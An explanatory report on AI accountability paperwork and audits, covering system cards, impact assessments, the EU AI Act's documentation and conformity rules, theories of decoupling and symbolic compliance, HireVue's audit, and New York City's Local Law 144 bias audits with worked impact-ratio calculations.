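| System card | The company releasing the system | Customers, researchers, journalists and regulators | What can the system do with its safeguards in place, and which risks did the company test? |
| Impact assessment | The organisation that plans to use the system | Its managers, regulators and sometimes the public | Whom could the system harm, and what will the organisation do about it? |
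| Log | Software, automatically | Auditors and investigators | What happened on this occasion? |

A model card and a system card can differ considerably, because a chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters and connections to other software. A model that gives dangerous advice in testing might be safe behind a good filter, and a harmless one might become risky once it can send emails.

Cards and datasheets usually describe a system at the time of release. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, illustrate this limit with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer. Months later, the bank's underwriters tell the customer that the mortgage was unsuitable. The bank adapted the model from another company's product, so the original model card is of little help. Investigators need to know which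 version was running that day, what instructions it had, whether anyone had made an emergency fix, and who had approved it. Banks often keep these facts in separate systems and email threads.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian propose an audit trail, a time-ordered record that links each technical change to the person who authorised it. They describe an imaginary clinic where software drafts visit notes and patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up. Investigators there would want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. The researchers built working software to record such events but did not try it on a real incident. The trail is tamper-evident, so an investigator can detect whether someone has altered an entry, but it can't ensure that staff entered the true reason for an approval, or entered anything at all.

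### Impact assessments and the choice of what to count

An impact assessment identifies harms that a system might cause in the future. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because its result is open-ended, typically a prioritized list of risks, whereas an auditor has to decide whether the system passes.

Canada's federal government has required algorithmic impact assessments since 2019. Before a federal institution starts using an automated decision system, its staff must complete a questionnaire, and they must update it when the system changes. The version that Cen and Alur describe has 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. In the 2024 version, an institution that scored at least 80% of the available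 mitigation points had its risk score cut by 15%. This could move a system from the third level to the second, where software may decide without a person's direct involvement.

So the people who wrote the questions and set the points partly determined which systems would count as high-impact. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues made a more general version of this argument in 2021, distinguishing harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which are whatever the participants in an assessment agree to measure and report. An agency that assesses its benefits software might count wrongful refusals but not the claimants who give up because the online form confuses them. The agency then doesn't have to explain the harm to those claimants, because the assessment doesn't treat it as an impact.

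Any assessment or set of audit criteria has to leave something out. This is a bigger problem when the organisation being assessed chooses what to include, because it has a reason to pick impacts that are cheap to measure and easy to reduce. Metcalf and colleagues want the people a system affects to help define its impacts.

### Documentation and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of documentation for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A provider, roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must write technical documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements and gives the authorities enough information to check. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, according to the official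 text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers must also design their systems to record events automatically.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment* against these requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises for the task. AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the rules for that product, which often require an outside body. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) therefore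 overstates the role of notified bodies when it says they are responsible for evaluating high-risk systems in hiring, education, law enforcement and other fields.

For a typical hiring tool, the conformity assessment is a first-party audit. The main outside check comes later, when a national market surveillance authority may ask for the documentation. These authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin only in member states that have set up their authorities.

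In December 2026, the authorities can't yet enforce most of the duties described here, because the EU has postponed them. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The delay covers technical documentation, logging, conformity assessment, and the fundamental rights impact assessments that public bodies, banks and some other users of high-risk systems will have to make. The EU's AI Office will write a template questionnaire for those impact assessments, and its choice of questions will raise the issue that Metcalf and colleagues described.

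Lawmakers explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. This is a serious reason for delay, since a provider can't assess a system properly without criteria. But the delay also means that a company that puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

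Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. These rules cover frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company that uses one of these models to rank job applicants has another year before it must document its own system.

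### How auditors work and what their tools leave out

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 individuals at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing, interviewed ten leaders in the field, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision.

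The auditors had little influence over what organisations did after an audit. Asked which needs went unmet, 28 of 43 said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. About 80% had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. That figure counts auditors, so it doesn't show what share of their recommendations organisations ignored. No first-party auditor lacked the necessary data or technical access, while 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. These groups were very small, with only 11 third-party auditors in the whole survey. Most respondents were American, and the survey predates the widespread use of chatbots.

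Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, examined the tools that auditors can use. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations and collected examples ranging from software to checklists. Their final catalogue has 435 tools. An earlier version with 390 gives these counts for seven stages of an audit:

| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Discovering harms to investigate | 43 |
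| Identifying and managing standards | 184 |
| Getting access through the company's own systems | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |
| Advocacy, such as organising for changes | 13 |

The counts total more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. Almost three-quarters of the entries concern standards or performance. The largest group is less practical than it looks, since 75 of its 184 tools are statements of principles or similar documents, and only 8% of the group include code or data.

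A count of tools is only a rough guide to what auditors lack, because one good incident database may be more useful than ten checklists, and an auditor can communicate a finding with an ordinary report and a phone call to a journalist. The search also covered mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. Still, the pattern fits the survey. Of the steps in the earlier calculation of a victim's chance of a remedy, most of these tools help with finding a fault, and few help with bringing it before a forum or persuading that forum to act.

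The practitioners also described trouble getting evidence. Some online platforms had raised the price of the data connections auditors used, and programs that collect data from websites broke constantly. Companies often asked auditors to explain the purpose of a study before granting access, which gave the companies a chance to prepare. One auditor from a civil society group told Ojewale and colleagues, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," which would require a legal power that software can't supply.

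## Why do organisations produce audits and paperwork that change nothing?

Some companies that keep their data from outside researchers still pay for an audit, publish a favourable summary and train their staff in fairness. Sociologists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations besides dishonesty, and most of them would hold even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone.

### Audits as a source of legitimacy

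John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as signs of a properly run organisation. The standard explanation had been that these structures help managers to coordinate work. An organisation that has them gains legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. For example, an employer that can't tell a good bias audit from a poor one may still refuse to buy software that hasn't been audited.

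These structures often fit badly with the daily work, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They avoid collecting figures that might embarrass them and choose goals that are easier to meet. A hospital, for instance, counts the patients it treats rather than those it cures. Inspections continue but are mostly ceremonial. The arrangement lasts because staff and outsiders trust that everyone is doing their job in good faith, and overlook signs to the contrary. Meyer and Rowan insist that this trust is not fraudulent, and that staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running.

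They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, and a court can condemn a defective one, but it is much harder to prove that a school taught a graduate nothing. Hiring software is also hard to judge, because rejected applicants rarely learn how it scored them or who else applied. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* contrasts algorithm audits with financial ones. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed, its auditor, Ernst & Young, suffered public damage for missing an alleged $2 billion fraud. A vendor whose software discriminates is unlikely to go bankrupt, so its auditor has less to fear from a mistake.

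### Checking the controls instead of the work

The accounting scholar Michael Power's explanation is that auditors can't examine everything a large organisation does, so they examine the system it uses to check itself. At a bank, an auditor might confirm that a policy requires fairness tests and that a manager signed off each test, without looking at any loans. This can be a sensible use of time, since the bank's controls operate all year and the auditor visits only briefly. But it goes wrong when nobody checks whether the controls would catch an unfair loan decision.

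*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) argues that audits also change the organisations they examine. Staff create records and numerical targets so that there is something to audit, and then work towards those targets. A summary of Power's research for the REF, the UK government's assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits in the public sector. These promised to judge whether policies worked but tended to measure outputs and costs.

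Writing in The Independent in 1994, Power argued that business and the public sector need demanding audits to prevent fraud and waste, but that Britain had mistakenly let a narrow kind of audit displace local and face-to-face forms of accountability. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect something similar as traditional accounting firms take on audits of online platforms. They warn that the firms' standard procedures, tight timetables and subcontracting could crowd out the more ambitious methods that researchers have developed. Their forecast was based partly on the firms' marketing and submissions to public consultations.

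### When courts accept the symbols

Meyer, Rowan and Power explain why organisations and auditors settle for appearances. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, asked why the legal system doesn't stop them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers uncertain how to comply. Many responded with written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman described this as *symbolic compliance*, the use of structures that signal attention to a law but may do little to achieve its aims. For example, an equal-opportunity office may have no authority to change a manager's decision.

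The symbols then began to affect how courts interpreted the law. As more employers adopted them, lawyers assured clients that the symbols would protect against lawsuits, and made the same argument to judges. Many judges had led or represented large organisations, and some came to treat a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman calls this process *legal endogeneity*, because the organisations that a law regulates shape what the law means.

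*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. They did so most when plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something a judge could not observe, such as an employer's intentions. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on these structures without examining whether they worked. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more.

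The second result does not prove that employers won because of these structures. A judge who had already decided in the employer's favour might have cited its grievance procedure to support the decision, and some employers with good procedures may have discriminated less. But the studies show that many judges accepted a structure without asking whether it worked. A judge could treat a vendor's bias audit the same way.

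Ari Waldman extended Edelman's theory to data protection. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and watched demonstrations of those products. Privacy laws often state duties broadly and leave companies and their suppliers to turn them into procedures. Waldman argues that people have come to treat training sessions, audits and paper trails as privacy protection itself. His interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry think about compliance, but they can't show how much privacy consumers lost as a result. Someone also has to turn vague duties into procedures, so paperwork alone is not a sign of failure.

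### Two kinds of decoupling

Paperwork can fail even when staff follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two gaps. In *policy–practice decoupling*, an organisation does not do what its policy requires. For example, a company might promise to test its hiring software every year and never do so. In *means–ends decoupling*, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

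An invented example shows how the second gap can arise. A vendor tests its software every year, as promised, by pooling the results from its two clients. At the first client, 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men pass. At the second, 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men pass. In the pooled data, 48% of women and 51% of men pass, so the women's rate is about 95% of the men's, well above the 80% guideline. At the second client alone, the women's rate is 50% of the men's. Everyone has followed the procedure, so an auditor who checks whether the vendor ran its annual test will find nothing wrong.

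Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell think means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more important kind, partly because outside pressure now pushes organisations to do what their policies say. They expect this decoupling to make organisations more complex, keep them constantly reforming and draw resources away from their main goals. A company with this problem may have a large, busy compliance department.

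Decoupling can also happen without a plan. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where head office didn't coordinate the response, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. Policymakers may also be partly responsible. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that they sometimes promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to adopt it only for show.

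### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu apply these concerns to AI in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They define *audit-washing* as the use of an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, to give false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. The term is modelled on greenwashing, in which a company claims environmental credit for trivial steps. Audit-washing is narrower than decoupling because it involves a claim to an audience. A useless audit wastes money, but it misleads outsiders only when someone cites it as proof that a system is safe, fair or lawful.

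Goodman and Tréhu blame much of the problem on the vagueness of the word "audit", which can mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous outside investigation. They want every audit to make clear who conducted it, what they examined, why and by what standards. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, also complained about the lack of a shared vocabulary.

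After privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. These assessments measure the programme against the company's own goals, not an independent standard. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that Google had submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against the company, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment may have accurately measured the programme against Google's goals, but a reader who took it as evidence of lawful conduct would have been misled.

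A weak audit could be worse than none if it discourages further questions. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a blog post published through the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that regulators who see a completed audit may decide not to investigate, and that paid auditors feel pressure to choose fairness measures their client will pass. The post relies on well-known cases of biased software and does not compare audited companies with unaudited ones, so it remains unknown how often audits have this effect.

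### What HireVue's auditors examined and what HireVue announced

HireVue's audit helps separate a weak audit from a misleading claim, because both the auditor's report and the company's announcement survive. HireVue sells video-interview software, and its customers have included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. By 2020 critics were saying its algorithms were biased, according to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021). The company hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had written a well-known book on the dangers of algorithms.

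ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments to hire students and other people early in their careers. Candidates recorded answers to interview questions and played psychometric games. The software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and communication, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest.

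ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and what that would mean for them, then discussed with HireVue which concerns were most urgent and what the company would do about them. It did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models independently, as Brookings points out. HireVue already compared pass rates for different groups, and withheld any assessment with a large and statistically significant gap. ORCAA described this procedure in detail but published no pass rates for any real assessment. It examined the company's check for bias rather than the scores, which is the mechanism Power describes.

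HireVue announced the results on 12 January 2021. In several places HireVue (2021) departed from what its auditor had written:

| Subject | ORCAA's report | HireVue's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The use that ORCAA examined | "not necessarily common or representative" of the business | "a representative use case" |
| Main conclusion | "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | The same sentence, with "[HireVue]" in place of "The" |
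| Assessments designed for a particular client | Outside the audit | No mention |
| Whether HireVue had made the promised changes | ORCAA accepted the company's word | No mention |

The substitution in the second row made a conclusion about the audited assessments seem to cover all of HireVue's assessments. The announcement did go on to explain that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called that assessment representative, which ORCAA had specifically declined to do. In HireVue's favour, the audit did not simply cover the easiest product, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness.

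The omission of client-specific assessments was more serious. Some of these predict how an employer would rate a candidate's later performance, and managers' ratings can reflect prejudice as well as ability. Brookings thinks the audit left out the types of model most likely to produce biased results. Even the assessments it covered were used by only a minority of customers. HireVue told Fortune (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021) that only about 20% used its predictive scoring at all. Because of the non-disclosure agreement, few people could compare the report with the announcement.

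HireVue announced on the same day that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments, and news headlines linked the decision to the audit. But the company said the two were independent, and ORCAA recorded that the change had begun before the audit. Older assessments kept the feature until their annual review.

HireVue was responsible for most of the audit-washing, since ORCAA plainly stated the limits of its work. But ORCAA also wrote in its report that HireVue's decision to seek an audit and act on the findings was evidence that the company cared about fairness, while acknowledging that it had not checked whether HireVue had acted on them.

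### Five questions for any audit

An audit is *performative* when it gives the appearance of accountability but no possible finding would change what the accountable party does. A clean result doesn't show that an audit is performative, because a sound system should pass even a demanding one. The theories above identify several reasons an audit may change nothing. The inspection may be too ceremonial to find a fault, or may examine the controls when the fault is in the decisions. A finding may also reach only an office without authority, or be overlooked because everyone assumes good faith. These possibilities suggest five questions.

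| Question | What outsiders may see if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Could the audit have produced an adverse finding? | A report that describes procedures but gives no test results or criteria for failure |
| Would the finding have concerned the question that matters? | A narrow scope beneath a broad headline |
| Would it have reached someone with power over the system? | A summary or certificate, with the full report confidential and no regulator or senior manager named as its recipient |
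| Would that person have had to respond? | Promises to consider the recommendations, without a deadline or a penalty for ignoring them |
| Could others have checked the result? | Problems marked as "resolved", with no data, software version or repeat test |

HireVue's audit does poorly on most of them. ORCAA could have found bias in the scores only if the company's own documents revealed it. The accuracy check compared the software's scores with those that trained reviewers would have given, which doesn't show whether the candidates would do the job well. Senior people at HireVue knew about the findings, and the company drew up a list of changes, but no outside body could require it to make them, and nobody independent confirmed the results.

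The pymetrics examination was better. Brookings reports that the researchers studied seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, and had access to data and source code. They didn't tell the company in advance what they would examine, and they kept the right to publish. They could have found something embarrassing, and the public would have heard about it. But they didn't publish bias figures for the finished models, so outsiders still had to trust their judgement on the fifth question.

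An audit can also do well on the early questions and fail on later ones. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The 89-page final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions about posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. As Goodman and Tréhu point out, nothing obliged it to do more. The audit did have some effect. The company committed to appointing a senior civil rights official, and the lead auditor, Laura Murphy, later defended the audit's "tangible outcomes".

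Laws also differ on what must happen after an audit. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software but doesn't bar them from using a tool that does badly. The EU requires large online platforms to respond in writing to their auditors' recommendations, though that duty alone doesn't require them to fix the problems.

The five questions help find an audit's weak points, but an audit that fails one may still be useful. A confidential audit can help a well-meaning company repair its software even though outsiders learn nothing from it. But the company can't reasonably ask outsiders to trust it because of that audit.

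### What symbolic measures can still achieve

Defenders of weak audits and voluntary commitments argue that even measures adopted for show can give people inside a company leverage. A fairness officer appointed to improve the company's image still has a title and a reason to ask awkward questions. HireVue's audit offers some support for this. The company's software sent about 5% of videos to a human to score, usually because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in human review rates. But the auditor, ORCAA, did not report what scores these candidates then received, so it's unclear whether the change helped them.

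Research on employers suggests that leverage of this kind depends on outside pressure. In the studies that Krieger and colleagues review, hiring and promotion goals and timetables agreed with a federal regulator increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little and may have harmed some minority groups. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, treats when symbolic structures become effective as an open question.

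Another argument is that critics can hold a company to its public claims. HireVue's critics could expose its exaggeration because ORCAA had put the audit's limits in writing. But criticism is a mild consequence, and the evidence that such statements help people in court is weaker. The applicants suing Workday, for example, could not use its fact sheet on bias testing to obtain the test data. A false public claim might lead to action under consumer protection law, but only if a regulator found out that it was false and decided to pursue it.

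Voluntary audits may also build skills that later laws require. ORCAA's notice of the HireVue audit, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), now appears on a website that offers bias audits under New York City's law. HireVue later hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for an external audit in response to that law. When announcing it, HireVue argued that vendors should share the duty to audit and asked for standard requirements with clear criteria. These examples show that companies carried their experience from voluntary audits into required ones, but not that the later audits were better.

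Edelman's theory is a reason for caution about this last benefit. Regulators writing new rules often consult companies and auditors with experience, and may adopt their methods because those are available and familiar. This would spread good practice quickly if the early audits were demanding, but if they mostly checked documents that the company had written, the law could end up requiring that kind of audit of every employer.

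## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits, but New York City has required employers to have their hiring software independently audited for bias since July 2023. It was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial AI software. The city council passed the requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021. Its sponsor, council member Laurie Cumbo, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices. Three groups of researchers have since studied the law, and the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, has examined the agency that enforces it.

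### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. This includes remote jobs associated with a city address, according to JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers and agencies may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

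The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The audit compares the tool's results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. It doesn't have to consider age or disability, two of the three kinds of discrimination Derek Mobley alleges against Workday. The employer then posts a summary of the audit results on the careers pages of its website. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

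An employer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, mainly because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

The law also sets no pass mark. An employer could publish an audit showing that its software advances white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants, and keep using it without breaking Local Law 144. The imaginary lending law discussed earlier is very similar, since it fines lenders for hiding their results but not for bad ones. Other discrimination laws still apply. The city expected the risk of lawsuits, bad publicity and applicants' choices to push employers towards fairer tools.

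### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The audits use two simple measures. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the women's impact ratio is:

0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb. Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't establish whether there was illegal discrimination.

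The number of applicants matters too, but the ratio ignores it. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women advance, the ratio is only 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8. If 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,250 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is higher, at 0.85, even though chance could hardly explain a gap of 750 people.

Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can miss a large disparity among the top candidates. In an invented example, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.92. The employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women. The ratio of their interview rates is 0.43, which the law doesn't require anyone to calculate.

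### How the scope narrowed

The council's definition covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but the council left the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to work out what that meant. The department proposed rules in September 2022 and again in December, and held a public hearing after each proposal, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

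Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed the 46 comments that people and organisations submitted in the last round. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, including some of the researchers themselves, and ten from companies that develop hiring systems or run employment platforms. Vendors and platforms generally thought the law was too broad. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. The words stayed, and the final rule gave them a narrow meaning. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

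1. relies on it alone;
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion;
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different duties. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and references 30% each, needs an audit. If it instead gave the interview 40%, and the score and references 30% each, it wouldn't need one, provided the score never decided a case alone or overruled the other evidence. Applicants can't see these weights, and many employers have probably never written them down.

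Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The comments fit this account, since the industry wanted to keep the wording and the department kept it. They don't show how much the lobbying influenced the department, which may also have wanted to spare employers an audit of every minor tool. The employer initially decides whether the law applies, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

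### Why a missing audit proves so little

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 trained students at Cornell University searched for the audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In the autumn of 2023, they found that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

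The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases where outsiders find no evidence of compliance and can't tell whether the law applied. They reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, and list seven possible explanations, only some of which involve wrongdoing by the employer.

| Why the searchers found nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated tool | No |
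| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is mistaken |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |
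| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may have been right, but nobody outside these companies could check, so the study can't estimate how many employers broke the law.

The last explanation in the table was a real problem. Students who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Some employers put the documents in a website's footer or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

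Some employers also appear to have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8. It didn't reply when Wright and colleagues contacted it, and it may have stopped using the tool.

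An employer may have a financial reason to hide a poor audit, which is the kind applicants have the most reason to want to see. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, although the researchers found it unclear whether the law counts violations by tool, applicant or job advert. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give the plaintiffs evidence.

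### The auditors' view

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but thought the law worked badly. Much of their difficulty arose because the law regulated only employers. The employer needed an audit, but the vendor often held the data and had no duty to share it. Confidentiality agreements between the two companies also blocked some auditors. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to press it aggressively for data.

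The rules also gave little guidance on which data to choose. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor denied doing this, and the interviews don't show that anyone did, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell if someone had.

Some clients had never collected data on sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population is. Auditors reported that others guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. If a guess puts people in the wrong groups, the impact ratio can be wrong even when every calculation is correct.

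The auditors also disagreed about what independence required. Several worked for companies they already had a business relationship with, and some thought close cooperation improved the audit. Others believed an independent auditor must not advise clients, and they didn't call themselves auditors because their own services included advice. Some employers had used another department of their own organisation, reasoning that it was independent enough. In the terms introduced earlier, that is a first-party audit.

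The interviews show how these problems arise but not how common they are. Not every auditor the researchers approached agreed to take part, and the interviews took place during the law's first months. A later study of the audits gives a better idea of the scale.

### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The team found reports from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

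At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The earlier study's figure, nine low ratios out of 386, is for individual ratios, not audits. One audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. The later sample is also larger. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. Employers published some unfavourable results, which suggests that they weren't all hiding bad news.

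The audits' numbers were often unreliable. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, generally because auditors had used different comparison groups. This should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, this removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

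#### Missing data

Some applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. This happened in 83% of the audits, and in several of them, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

The effect can be large. In the example above, 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advanced, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Now suppose there were another 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 42 out of 120, or 0.35, and their impact ratio would be:

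0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

If all 20 were women and all advanced, the women's rate would be 62 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.03. If only six of the 20 were women, all six were rejected, and the men's rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8. The published figure of 0.84 is therefore consistent with anything from a clear warning sign to a slight advantage for women.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate must be between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). They divided both limits by the rate of the most-selected group to get limits for the impact ratio. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lower limit was below 0.8.

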